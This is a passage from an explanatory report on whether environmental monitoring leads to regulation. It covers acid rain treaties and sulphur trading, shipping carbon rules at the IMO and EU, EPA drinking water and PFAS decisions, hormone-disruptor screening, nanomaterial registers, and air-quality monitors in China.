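The second sulphur protocol, signed in 1994, used the measurements much more directly. In 1988 the convention's governing body had decided to base new negotiations on critical loads. A critical load is the largest amount of pollution that an ecosystem can receive without lasting harm. Each country mapped its own critical loads, which were lower for a lake on granite than for one on chalk. The Canadians had proposed a cruder version in the early 1980s, with one figure for all but the most sensitive lakes. The Americans had objected that soils differ, and the maps dealt with much of that objection.

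The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, combined the maps, the blame matrices and estimates of what each country would have to spend. Its model searched for the national emission levels that would keep D_j below a chosen limit everywhere at the lowest total cost. Reaching the critical load everywhere was too expensive, so negotiators aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between deposition and the critical load. If 20 units were falling on an area that could tolerate 10, the target was 14.

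The resulting limits varied widely. Germany accepted a cut of 83 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000. Britain accepted 80 per cent but had until 2010, so bargaining still affected the dates. This is one of the clearest cases of a measurement programme determining the form of a rule. It happened nine years after governments had agreed on a much simpler limit.

### Chimney monitors and sulphur trading

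The American law of 1990 used a different kind of measurement. It gave power stations a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide. Companies that cut their emissions could sell or save their spare allowances, and those that emitted more than their allowances permitted had to buy extra. The first phase covered the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995. From 2000 the system covered about 3,200 units, with a national limit of 8.95 million tons a year.

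Trading of this kind works only if the government knows how much each plant emits. Congress therefore required continuous monitors in the chimneys. One instrument measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the gas and another measures how fast the gas flows. Multiplying the two gives the weight emitted. A large plant might release 60 million cubic feet of gas an hour containing 1,000 parts per million of sulphur dioxide. That comes to about 9,960 pounds of sulphur dioxide, which uses up roughly five allowances every hour. If a monitor failed, the company had to fill the gap with deliberately high estimates, which gave it a reason to repair the instrument quickly.

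At the end of each year, the EPA compared each plant's total emissions with its allowances. The fine was 2,000 dollars for every excess ton, while allowances in the 1990s usually cost less than 200 dollars each. Schmalensee and Stavins report that compliance was nearly 100 per cent. Researchers later tested the effect of similar monitors in a randomised trial in Gujarat, India.

Regulators could not have used any of NAPAP's surveys to enforce the law, because a survey of lakes can show that sulphur is doing damage but not that a particular plant has exceeded its allowance by 300 tons. The measurements they needed came with the law, after Congress had decided on a limit.

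### How the two continents compare

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Main programme began | 1980 | 1977, using older networks |
| First limit aimed at acid rain | 1990 | 1985 |
| First cuts due | 1995 | 1993 |
| Basis for the size of the cut | Cost and a campaign promise | A round number in 1985, critical loads and cost in 1994 |
| Enforcement | Chimney monitors and fines | National reporting, with no fines in the treaties |
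| Fall in sulphur dioxide | About 70 per cent from power stations, 1980 to 2010 | At least 80 per cent from all sources, from the peak to 2019 |

Europe cut its emissions first. By 1993 the countries that had joined the 1985 protocol had together reduced theirs by more than half, whereas American power stations emitted only about 7 per cent less in 1990 than in 1980. The United States later caught up. Its power stations reached the law's long-term limit in 2007 and emitted 5.1 million tons in 2010. By 2019, after further rules and a fall in the price of natural gas, they emitted less than 1 million tons.

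Regulation explains only part of each record. Some governments signed the European protocol because they already expected to meet it. Eastern European countries made little progress in the 1980s, and their emissions fell mainly because communist industry collapsed around 1990. In the United States, the deregulation of rail prices had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheaper in the Midwest. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the cheaper coal and two-thirds to the trading system.

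A reluctant party had less power to block the European treaties than the American law. Britain could refuse to sign the 1985 protocol but could not stop West Germany and Sweden from signing it. Opponents in Congress could block a national law for everyone, and they did so for most of a decade. The European protocols also carried no fines of their own, which probably made them easier to sign. Governments had to turn them into domestic law before any power station faced a penalty.

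The main harm from the American delay was to people's health, which few in the debate foresaw. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that damage the lungs and heart, but strong evidence of this accumulated only after 1990. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that the trading system produced benefits of 59 to 116 billion dollars a year at a cost of 0.5 to 2 billion, with more than 95 per cent of the benefits coming from better health. The lakes recovered more slowly than expected. If the estimates are even roughly right, one year of the full programme was worth at least a hundred times NAPAP's entire budget.

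NAPAP did little to reveal this. Janetos recalls that its health research mainly examined whether acid water would dissolve metals from municipal pipes, which proved a largely hypothetical concern. Swedish scientists had included deaths from sulphur pollution in a report for a 1972 United Nations conference. A longer American study of lakes would not have revealed the main benefit of cutting sulphur, because the researchers were measuring a different kind of harm.

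### Shipping: collect, analyse, decide

Ships produce about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, writes the rules for international shipping, and national governments enforce them. In 2011 the IMO adopted efficiency standards for the design of new ships. Governments also discussed putting a price on carbon but suspended the talks in 2013 without agreement.

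Under a plan the IMO adopted in 2016, ships would report their fuel use, the IMO would analyse the data, and governments would then decide what further measures, if any, were needed. From 2019, every ship above 5,000 gross tons (a measure of volume) had to report how much of each fuel it burned, how far it sailed and for how many hours. The country where the ship is registered checks the figures and passes them to an IMO database, which does not identify individual ships to the public.

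The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, supported this sequence. It said that governments needed reliable figures before they could decide whether further rules were necessary. Its support was also partly an attempt to avoid having two regulators, since it hoped a single global system would persuade the European Union to give up its own.

In 2018, before any ship had reported data, governments agreed that shipping should cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of transport by at least 40 per cent between 2008 and 2030. The data did influence the next measure, a carbon-intensity rating that the IMO adopted in 2021. The rating took effect in 2023 and gives each ship a grade from A to E every year. The IMO used the figures for 2019 to decide what a typical ship of each type and size should score.

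For most ships, the rating uses this formula:

carbon intensity = carbon dioxide emitted ÷ (carrying capacity × distance sailed)

Suppose a ship that can carry 80,000 tonnes burns 6,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil in a year and sails 60,000 nautical miles. The fuel produces about 18,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which gives a score of 3.9 grams per tonne of capacity per mile. The score uses capacity because the 2016 rules did not require ships to report their actual cargo, which many owners considered commercially sensitive. An empty ship burns less fuel than a full one, so sailing empty can improve its rating. In 2024 the IMO agreed to add cargo to the data it collects.

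The rating has little force. A ship that gets an E, or a D three years running, must write a plan for improvement, but the IMO's rules impose no fine and do not stop it from sailing. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that, on the IMO's measure, the carbon intensity of shipping was 33.1 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2008, which seems close to the goal for 2030. The IMO's own study put the improvement at about 21 or 22 per cent by 2018, so roughly two-thirds of it came before the reporting system began. Larger ships and slower sailing explain much of that earlier improvement.

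### The global carbon price, 2025 and 2026

A stronger rule seemed near in April 2025, when governments approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would have set two limits on the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, both tightening every year. A ship would have paid 100 dollars for each tonne of emissions between the stricter and looser limits, and 380 dollars for each tonne above the looser one. The money would have gone into a fund for cleaner ships and for poorer countries.

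Adopting the framework required a two-thirds majority of the treaty's parties present and voting. In October 2025, after the United States had threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, governments voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, which required only a simple majority.

In spring 2026 the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the talks were "back on track", according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). The organisation planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December, but when delegates arrived in London they learned that the regular committee would use that day instead. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that a working group had just ended without an agreed text and that several delegations were arguing that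 the treaty did not allow compulsory payments at all.

The meeting ended on 4 December without a vote on the framework. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers led the opposition, joined by some countries with large shipping registers. American officials reportedly threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of countries that supported the plan, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote would make later work on guidelines, verification and certification harder, since that work needs the cooperation of the governments that would have lost.

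Delegates left with a three-page outline for a new legal text. The text would begin with a single limit that later splits into two, but the outline doesn't specify when the split would happen or how strict the limits would be. Companies could also meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping and keeping the returns. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that this could reward firms for missing their targets. Governments plan to negotiate the text in April 2027 and could adopt it at another session that October. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from January 2030.

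Opponents objected to the price and to who would pay it, and better fuel data would not have changed their minds. The IMO nevertheless started a fifth study of shipping's greenhouse gas emissions in 2026 to provide "a basis for future decision-making", according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *IMO’s Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 84) Concluded in London* (2026).

Delay has lasting effects here, because a ship can operate for 25 years or more. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that with every year that passes, owners order more vessels that burn fossil fuels. In reply to similar concerns, Dominguez said that many new orders are for ships that can use two kinds of fuel. These ships can still run on oil, and without a price on emissions their owners have little reason to pay more for cleaner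 fuel.

### The European Union's carbon price for ships

The EU passed its ship reporting law in 2015, a year before the IMO adopted its own. The EU law covers ships above 5,000 gross tons that call at European ports, whatever flag they fly, and its first reporting year was 2018. Companies must have an independent verifier check their figures. The EU publishes the results for each ship by name and collects data on the cargo carried. These differences make the European data more useful to charterers and researchers, but both systems start from how much fuel a ship burned.

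The European Commission had presented reporting as the first step towards limiting emissions. In 2018 EU legislators added a date, writing in the preamble to a revised carbon market law that action on shipping, by either the IMO or the EU, should start from 2023. The preamble was not legally binding, but it made further delay harder to defend. In 2021 the Commission proposed adding ships to the carbon market, and legislators gave final approval in 2023.

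Since January 2024, shipping companies have had to hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide covered by the law. The law covers all emissions on voyages between European ports and half of those on voyages to or from ports elsewhere. Companies had to hand over allowances for 40 per cent of the covered emissions in 2024, 70 per cent in 2025 and all of them in 2026. A company that falls short pays a fine of at least 100 euros a tonne and still owes the allowances. If it falls short for two or more years, European ports can refuse its ships. The effect on emissions is still hard to see, partly because attacks in the Red Sea sent many ships on the much longer route around Africa in the same years.

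| | IMO | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting law adopted | 2016 | 2015 |
| First year of data | 2019 | 2018 |
| First limit or price with a penalty | None by December 2026 | 2024 |
| Time from reporting law to price | At least 13 years | Under 9 years |

Since the two authorities were measuring nearly the same thing, data quality cannot explain much of this gap. The EU had a soft deadline for action. It also had a carbon market, operating since 2005, so it could add ships to an existing system with its own registry and fines. Similarly, the EPA in 1982 could lower the limit on lead without asking Congress for a new kind of power. The IMO had to create its price, its fund and its method of certifying fuels all at once.

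Reluctant governments also had less power in Brussels than at the IMO. A law of this kind needs the support of 55 per cent of EU member states with 65 per cent of the population, so Greece, Malta and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, could not have stopped it alone. At the IMO, a group with just over a third of the votes can defeat an amendment, and its members can press others to delay one.

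The two systems have affected each other throughout. The prospect of European reporting encouraged shipowners to support a global system, and they now want a global price to replace the European one, so that no ship pays twice for the same emissions. If the IMO has not adopted a global carbon price by 2028, EU law requires the Commission to report on whether to charge for more than half of the emissions on voyages between Europe and the rest of the world.

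## Counting outcomes: drinking water, hormone-disrupting chemicals and nanomaterials

Acid rain and ship emissions are famous cases, so they cannot show how often measurement leads to a rule. Some less famous programmes publish a list of everything they consider, so anyone can count how many items ended in a limit, how many in a refusal to set one, and how many in no decision. The list for American drinking water goes back to 1998.

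### The American sequence for drinking water

Congress used to require the EPA to regulate 25 new drinking water contaminants every three years. In 1996, amid concern about the number and pace of these rules, it replaced the quota with a sequence of four steps:

1. Every five years, the EPA publishes a Contaminant Candidate List of unregulated chemicals and microbes that may need a limit.
2. Every five years, it orders water suppliers to test for up to 30 unregulated contaminants. All suppliers serving more than 10,000 people take part, along with a sample of smaller ones.
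3. Every five years, it decides whether to regulate at least five contaminants from the list.
4. If it decides to regulate one, it has 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 to finish it, with a possible extension of nine months. Suppliers then usually have three years to comply.

The EPA can decide to regulate a contaminant only if it may harm health, it occurs (or probably occurs) in water supplies often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and the head of the agency judges that a limit would meaningfully reduce the risk.

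This is a measurement-first strategy written into law. Unlike the American acid rain programme, it has a trigger, because the EPA must make decisions by a fixed date. But the EPA chooses which contaminants to decide on, so it can meet the deadline by declining to regulate five that hardly anyone drinks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the choices made in 2003 and 2008. Its *Safe Drinking Water Act* (2011) concluded that the EPA had picked contaminants for which it had data, without considering which ones most threatened public health.

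### From 209 chemicals to two limits

The campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) counted the results of the whole sequence in September 2026. The figures below come from its *Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026) and leave out microbes.

| Stage | Chemicals or chemical groups |
|---|---|
| Listed as candidates, 1998 to 2026 | 209 |
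| Included in national monitoring | 122 |
| Given a final decision | 41 |
| Chosen for regulation | 3 |
| Given an enforceable limit | 2 |

The two chemicals with limits are PFOA and PFOS, two of the PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals used in nonstick coatings, food wrappers and fire suppressants. PEER's press release *EPA’s “Historic Action” to Curb Microplastics in Drinking Water Meaningless* (2026) puts the number of limits now in effect at zero, because suppliers do not yet have to meet these two. It gives the starting date as 2031, but that date is only proposed, and the legal date is still April 2029. It also reports that 30 of the 31 final decisions on monitored chemicals were refusals to regulate. This count appears to omit all three decisions to regulate, although suppliers had tested for each of those chemicals.

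PEER's count of two leaves out four other PFAS, which the EPA regulated in 2024 without first listing them individually. It also leaves out perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel that can interfere with the thyroid gland. The EPA put perchlorate on its first list in 1998 and provisionally decided against a limit in 2008. GAO found that a senior official had told staff to prepare that decision, following an agreement with other federal agencies. It also found that key EPA scientists thought the agency had misrepresented their findings on how sensitive different age groups were to perchlorate.

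The EPA reversed itself in 2011 and decided to regulate perchlorate. It proposed a limit in 2019, then withdrew the 2011 decision in 2020, citing newer data and analyses. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had no power to withdraw it. The EPA proposed a limit again in 2026 and, according to PEER, must finish the rule by May 2027, 29 years after the first listing. Massachusetts and California adopted their own limits in 2006 and 2007, so counting only national rules also leaves out some state regulation.

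### The PFAS limits in 2026

PFOA and PFOS went through all four steps. The EPA listed them in 2009, had suppliers test for them from 2013 to 2015, decided in 2021 to regulate them, and set limits in April 2024. Suppliers must comply by April 2029, twenty years after the listing.

Measurement directly determined how strict these limits were. The EPA's health goal for both chemicals is zero, because the agency could not identify a safe dose. The law requires it to set the limit as close to that goal as feasible, and it chose 4 parts per trillion, the lowest concentration that laboratories could measure reliably.

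For the other four PFAS, the EPA combined two steps. In March 2023 it proposed to regulate them and, in the same document, proposed the limits. The final rule allows 10 parts per trillion each of PFHxS, PFNA and a group known as GenX. It also limits mixtures of these three and a fourth chemical, PFBS, using a sum:

PFHxS ÷ 10 + PFNA ÷ 10 + GenX ÷ 10 + PFBS ÷ 2,000

The total must not exceed 1. Water with 8 parts per trillion each of PFHxS and PFNA scores 1.6, which is too high even though each chemical is within its own limit.

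By combining the steps, the EPA avoided waiting for a new round of monitoring that had just begun. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* (2026), a briefing for Congress, provides figures for checking whether the missing data would have mattered. In 2023 the EPA used older monitoring and state records to estimate that about 4,300 suppliers would need to act under the whole PFAS rule. In 2024, with about a quarter of the new results, it raised the estimate to 5,100. By January 2026 the new monitoring indicated that about 5,300 suppliers had levels above the limits. The first estimate was about a fifth too low and the second about 4 per cent. The split between large and small suppliers may have changed, but complete data would probably not have changed the decision.

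The EPA now says it broke the law by taking the steps in the wrong order. In May 2026 it proposed removing the limits for the four chemicals on this ground alone, without disputing its earlier findings about their health effects or how common they are. It estimates that removing the limits would reduce the annual cost of the 2024 rule by less than 1 per cent. It also proposed giving suppliers until 2031 to comply with the limits on PFOA and PFOS if they apply and meet certain conditions.

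*EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reported that neither proposal was final on 21 November 2026, so the 2024 requirements still apply. A federal appeals court is also considering a challenge to those requirements by industry and water utilities. *PFAS in Drinking Water*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, reports that the court refused in January to strike down the four limits without full consideration and heard arguments in September.

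When the law sets the order of steps, opponents can thus attack a rule even if they do not dispute its evidence. The law also forbids the EPA from making an existing limit less protective of health. The Congressional Research Service notes that this may encourage the agency to be especially cautious before adopting a limit.

### How many refusals were sound?

In most of its final decisions, the EPA chose not to regulate. It declined to regulate 20 contaminants in 2003 and 2008 combined, 4 in 2016, 6 in 2021 and 9 in 2026. These counts include one microbe.

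The nine determinations from March 2026 look sound. EPA's *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026) compares the monitoring results for each contaminant with a health reference level, a concentration that officials use to judge whether the contaminant occurs at worrying levels. For four of the nine, no supplier recorded a result above that level. Microcystins, toxins from blue-green algae, were the worst case. They exceeded their reference level at least once in 0.2 per cent of water systems, which served 0.06 per cent of the population covered.

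Such figures are reassuring only if the tests could have detected a problem. In all nine cases, the lowest concentration that laboratories had to report was at or below the health level. For the insecticide permethrin, it was 0.04 micrograms per litre, compared with a health level of 3,000, while for microcystins the two figures were the same. The algae that produce microcystins also bloom in bursts, so an occasional sample can miss the worst days. The EPA partly addressed this by requiring samples twice a month for four months, excluding winter.

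The earlier refusals are harder to trust. Most of the first 20 relied on a finding that the contaminant was rare or absent in water supplies, but GAO found that for nine contaminants the EPA had used tests that were not sensitive enough to detect the substance at its health benchmark. The agency acknowledged the same weakness for two more chemicals in its next set of decisions. In these cases, the monitoring could not show whether the refusal was right or wrong.

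The drinking water tests used from 2013 to 2015 could detect PFAS only at concentrations above the limits that the EPA later proposed. If officials had taken every negative result to mean the water was clean, they would have missed many of the suppliers where more sensitive tests found PFAS ten years later.

The EPA's decisions not to regulate are also provisional. It declined to regulate 2,6-dinitrotoluene in 2008 and put it back on the draft list in 2026. It declined to regulate manganese in 2003, then ordered suppliers to test for it in a later monitoring round.

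### Missing and late data

About four-fifths of the listed chemicals have never had a final decision. Some were first listed in 2026, but 29 have been on at least four of the six lists, including three that have been on all six.

In 2026, the EPA made decisions on 9 of the 81 candidate contaminants and groups on the previous list. It had set aside 46 in the first stage of its review, mostly because they lacked adequate data on health effects or on how often they occurred in treated water. It studied the remaining 35 more closely and tested 14 of them against the legal conditions before deciding on the 9.

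Even when monitoring data exist, they usually arrive too late for the decision they were meant to inform. GAO's *Drinking Water* (2014) traces this to the timetable set by Congress. The law originally left two years between the publication of the monitoring list and the decisions. The EPA spent about a year preparing, suppliers tested in stages over three years, and checking and analysing the results took up to another year. Because the work took about five years, officials used the results in the next cycle of decisions. A contaminant typically waited about ten years from listing to decision. GAO expected two chemicals to wait 22 years, including the pesticide methyl bromide, which had been phased out in 2005.

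Old data can overstate or understate how common a chemical is, depending on whether its use has since fallen or grown. Use of several chemicals that suppliers tested for between 2001 and 2003 later fell sharply, so the results probably overstated how common they were a decade later. The auditors suggested that Congress change the timetable, but GAO confirmed in 2021 that Congress had not done so.

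The EPA still makes decisions years after the tests they rely on. Its March 2026 decisions used tests from 2013 to 2015 for molybdenum and from 2018 to 2020 for the other eight contaminants. The EPA released the last results from the newest round of testing, which covered 29 PFAS and lithium, on 27 August, according to Water Online's *EPA Releases Final UCMR 5 Drinking Water Data For PFAS And Lithium*.

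National data on microplastics may take even longer. The EPA added microplastics to its draft candidate list in April 2026 but left them out of the next monitoring round, which it proposed in July. Jenner & Block's *EPA Declines to Add Microplastics to Proposed UCMR 6* (2026) explains that no validated method was accurate and precise enough for a national survey, and that the agency could not develop one by the legal deadline in December. The monitoring list after that is due around the end of 2031. If that round also takes five years, national results will not be complete until about 2036.

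### What a low rate of rules can show

Two limits from 209 candidates is a rate of about 1 per cent. This rate differs from the probability of acting on a bad result, which had to exceed about 0.52 in the earlier worked example for a one-year study to be worthwhile. That probability covers only chemicals that turn out to be dangerous, and nobody knows how many of the 209 are. The EPA also uses the list to set research priorities, so a listing is more a sign that a chemical needs study than a finding that it is dangerous.

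A low rate would be good news if most candidates were harmless or rare, and the 2026 refusals show that some were. Other laws may also have removed the danger. For example, the insecticide profenofos, one of the nine contaminants, lost its American registration in 2018, so a limit on it in drinking water would have achieved little.

The count is stronger evidence about speed and completeness. After nearly thirty years, the sequence has produced no national limit that suppliers must already meet, and for most candidates the EPA has neither set a limit nor given reasons for declining to set one. By 2014 the EPA regulated more than 89 drinking water contaminants, none of them through the candidate list. The old quota may have forced some needless rules, so the larger number of limits does not show that it protected people better. The count also does not show what the EPA would have done after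 1996 without monitoring. It could have set more limits on weaker evidence, or it could have set none.

### Hormone-disrupting chemicals

In 1996 Congress also ordered the EPA to screen pesticides for effects on human hormones. The Food Quality Protection Act required the agency to design a screening programme within two years and start it within three, so testing should have begun by August 1999. Congress was mainly concerned about chemicals that imitate oestrogen. In 1998 an advisory committee recommended that the programme also cover male sex hormones and thyroid hormones, and check for effects on wildlife as well as people.

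The EPA planned two tiers of tests, the first to show whether a chemical could interact with a hormone system and the second to show whether it caused harm and at what dose. Before ordering companies to pay for these tests, the agency wanted to validate them by showing that different laboratories could run the same test and get consistent results. A test that works for an experienced research group may fail elsewhere because of differences in the animals, their feed or the way technicians handle samples.

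Validation took until 2009. The final first tier had eleven tests, five using cells or tissue and six using live rats, frogs or fish. The EPA sent its first orders that October, ten years after the deadline, for 67 chemicals: 58 active ingredients of pesticides and 9 other substances. Fifteen dropped out, mostly because manufacturers withdrew them from the relevant uses. In 2015 the agency published results for the remaining 52:

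| Result | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| No sign of interaction with the hormone systems | 20 |
| Possible interaction, but existing data sufficient to judge the risk low | 14 |
| Possible interaction, with further tests recommended | 18 |

Unlike the drinking water count, these results show how many of the tested chemicals gave cause for concern. About a third needed further review. That share cannot be applied to all pesticides because the EPA chose the first group by how widely people were exposed to them, not by how likely they were to disrupt hormones.

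In 2021 the EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the agency had still not ordered the second-tier tests for the 18 chemicals. Some staff told investigators that managers had instructed them to work as though the programme had been abolished. The EPA had also not ordered first-tier tests for the 109 chemicals on a second list it published in 2013. The screening had produced no direct limit on any chemical.

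By 2015 the EPA had developed faster methods, using automated cell tests and a computer model to estimate whether about 1,800 chemicals could act on the body's oestrogen receptors. Far fewer chemicals, 52, completed the full set of tests, but the faster methods covered only one kind of hormonal effect. The number of chemicals reported as screened therefore depends heavily on whether these narrower tests are counted.

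Farmworker and environmental groups sued the EPA in December 2022 over the unfinished work. In October 2023, the agency published a plan to build hormone testing into its regular reviews of pesticides and asked for more data on 30 of them.

The EPA's regular pesticide reviews had already produced the evidence for an emergency suspension. In 2013, during its review of the weedkiller DCPA, the agency demanded a study of how the chemical affects the thyroid before and after birth. The manufacturer didn't submit the study until 2022. In August 2024 the EPA suspended all use of DCPA immediately, concluding that exposure during pregnancy could alter a fetus's thyroid hormones. It was the agency's first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost forty years. The test took far too long, but the EPA already had the power to take the product off the market when it received the results.

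A 2009 European Union law barred pesticide ingredients with harmful hormonal effects, subject to narrow exceptions, and gave the European Commission until December 2013 to propose scientific criteria for identifying them. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden took it to court, and judges ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. The new criteria took effect in 2018. Passing the ban first did not remove the need for a workable definition, but the deadline gave Sweden grounds to sue when the Commission delayed.

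### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials contain particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). A substance can behave differently at this size, for example by entering cells more easily. In the 2000s, governments did not know which nanomaterials companies were selling or in what quantities, so a reporting scheme was a natural first step. The United States tried a voluntary scheme, and France later made reporting compulsory.

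The EPA ran its scheme for about two years from January 2008. Companies could send in what they already knew about their materials or agree to develop new data with the agency. About 30 companies and trade associations reported roughly 130 materials, but only four companies agreed to develop new data. In an interim review, the EPA estimated that participants had left out about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. A similar voluntary scheme in Britain received 13 submissions from 2006 to 2008.

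In 2013, France began requiring anyone who made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to declare it, with a fine of up to 3,000 euros for failing to do so. In the first year, hundreds of companies filed more than 3,000 declarations covering about 500,000 tonnes. Much of this was carbon black, silica and other substances that industry had used for decades.

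These totals exaggerate the difference between the two schemes. Several French distributors could declare the same material, so 3,000 declarations did not mean 3,000 materials. The countries also used different definitions. Even so, many times more companies reported in France, which has a much smaller economy. The obvious explanation is that France required companies to report, while a company that volunteered in America took on work and possible scrutiny that its competitors could avoid.

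Neither scheme led directly to a limit. The low American response helped make the case for mandatory reporting, and in 2017 the EPA adopted a rule requiring companies to file a one-time report on certain nanomaterials. Meanwhile, the agency restricted some carbon nanotubes under powers over new chemicals that it had held since the 1970s. For instance, it required protective equipment for workers.

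France suspended the use of titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles, as a food additive from 2020, and the EU banned it in food in 2022. The evidence came from French researchers, who reported harmful effects in rats in 2017, and from the EU's food safety agency, which concluded in 2021 that it could no longer rule out damage to DNA. The French register included titanium dioxide but was not the source of this evidence. Officials already knew the substance was in food because manufacturers had to list it among the ingredients.

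Belgium and Denmark set up their own registers, but the European Commission decided against an EU-wide one and paid for a public information website instead. The French register was better at counting companies than at describing particles. The agency that runs it reviewed the early declarations and found that much of the information on size, shape and surface was missing or unusable, although toxicologists need those details to judge whether a particle is dangerous.

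## Natural experiments: what changes when monitoring starts

Natural experiments come closer than counts of programmes to showing what would have happened without monitoring. Researchers can, for instance, compare cities that began monitoring on different dates. Air pollution suits this method because satellites recorded it for years before many cities had instruments on the ground.

### Monitors at US embassies

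In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing, worried about its staff's health, began measuring fine particles. These are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. It posted the readings on Twitter every hour. The State Department later installed monitors at embassies and consulates in dozens of other countries, many of which had little reliable monitoring of their own.

Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *U.S. Embassy Air-Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, used satellite estimates of fine particles from 1998 to 2019 for 466 cities outside the OECD, 50 of which had an embassy monitor by 2020. They compared the change in those 50 cities after monitoring started with the change over the same years in cities without a monitor. They estimated that monitoring reduced fine-particle levels by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. In Chinese cities, where the average exceeded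 50 in the 2000s, a reduction of that size would remove less than a tenth of the pollution.

Even so, the benefits were large compared with the cost of a monitor. Jha and La Nauze valued the avoided deaths at 127 million dollars a year for the median city. Hasan and Myllyvirta explain in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* that this figure counts only people within 10 kilometres of the embassy. They add that the monitors paid for themselves, because cleaner air reduced the extra pay the State Department gives diplomats for living in unhealthy places. The median embassy saved about 34,000 dollars a year, while a monitor cost under 10,000.

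The main weakness is that the State Department chose where to put the monitors. It may have favoured cities where concern about pollution was already growing, and those cities might have cleaned up anyway. A smaller problem is that scientists calibrate the satellite estimates against ground instruments, so a new monitor could slightly change the estimate for its own city. Jha and La Nauze also ran the analysis on a second dataset, which combines satellite observations with a model of the atmosphere.

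The study does not establish how posting air-quality readings on Twitter led to cleaner air. Google searches for terms such as "air quality" rose after a monitor started, so residents seem to have noticed. La Nauze suggested possible explanations to Stanford Social Innovation Review, including quiet pressure from the US government, campaigns by residents and changes in people's own behaviour. New regulation is another possibility, but the researchers did not record which governments adopted new rules.

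The State Department stopped publishing its embassies' air-quality readings in March 2025, citing a lack of funds, although it told embassies to keep the monitors running. Six countries lost their only source of air-quality data. Achanta and Aung (2025), in *Air quality indicators*, report that a journal withdrew its acceptance of their paper on Indian cities because other scientists could no longer check the data. Researchers may be able to test what happens when published readings stop, if they can find out whether pollution rose in the cities that lost them.

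### The Beijing monitor and China's standard

Beijing is the best-known case for the view that such readings lead to regulation. When the embassy started monitoring, Chinese cities reported an index that covered larger particles but not fine ones, and the embassy's readings usually looked worse. In 2009 a Foreign Ministry official complained to American diplomats that the data were confusing the public and could have social consequences. He asked them to restrict access to Americans, but the embassy kept publishing. In November 2010 one reading exceeded its scale, and the embassy's account described the air as "crazy bad", a label its programmers had written as a joke.

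China blocked Twitter, but people copied the readings onto Weibo, a Chinese equivalent. On some days of thick smog in autumn 2011, the embassy rated Beijing's air hazardous while the city rated it slightly polluted. Pan Shiyi, a property developer with millions of followers, ran an online poll asking whether China should adopt a standard for fine particles. Tens of thousands voted, and most wanted one that year.

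The government had been revising its air standards since before the poll. A draft from late 2010 included figures for fine particles only as a reference for local authorities, and a second draft in November 2011 made them national limits. Beijing began publishing its own fine-particle readings in January 2012, and the government adopted the standard the following month. It limited the annual average to 35 micrograms per cubic metre and was due to apply nationwide from 2016.

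Officials still objected to the embassy's monitor. In June 2012 a deputy environment minister said that foreign missions were breaking diplomatic rules by publishing such data, and that a single instrument could not represent a whole city. The second point was reasonable, but it soon mattered less because the government built its own network. The central government ordered 74 cities to install real-time monitoring by January 2013, another 116 a year later, and 177 more by November 2014.

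In January 2013, as the first cities were going online, northern China had nearly two weeks of extreme smog. That September the government issued an action plan with targets for cutting fine particles by 2017. Fine particle levels fell by more than 30 per cent on average in over 70 major cities over the life of the plan. Gary Locke, then the US ambassador, said he had never seen an American initiative have such an "immediate, dramatic impact".

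The change between the two drafts is the best evidence that public pressure affected the rule, since the first draft shows what officials had planned beforehand. The worst smog came after the standard, so it cannot explain the standard, though it may explain the action plan. Giving the embassy most of the credit is harder to justify. Barwick, Li and colleagues (2019), in *From Fog to Smog*, list other likely causes, including new medical evidence, environmental groups, social media and a growing middle class that wanted cleaner air. They also found that Beijing's residents could not use the embassy's readings effectively to avoid pollution, probably because most could not easily see them.

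If the embassy's readings in Beijing helped bring about a national policy, that policy would also have cleaned the air in Chinese cities without an American monitor. Any such cities in the statistical study's comparison group would have made the estimated effect too small, because comparing cities is a poor way to detect the effect of a policy that covers the whole country.

### Automatic monitors and honest figures

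China's new network provided another natural experiment. Under the old system, city officials collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which judged the officials partly on those readings. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied how the readings changed on the day each city switched to automatic reporting. They had data for 654 stations in 123 cities and focused on coarser particles, up to 10 micrometres across, because the stations measured these with the same equipment before and after the switch. Traffic and industry rarely change overnight, so a sudden jump in the readings would suggest that officials had been altering them.

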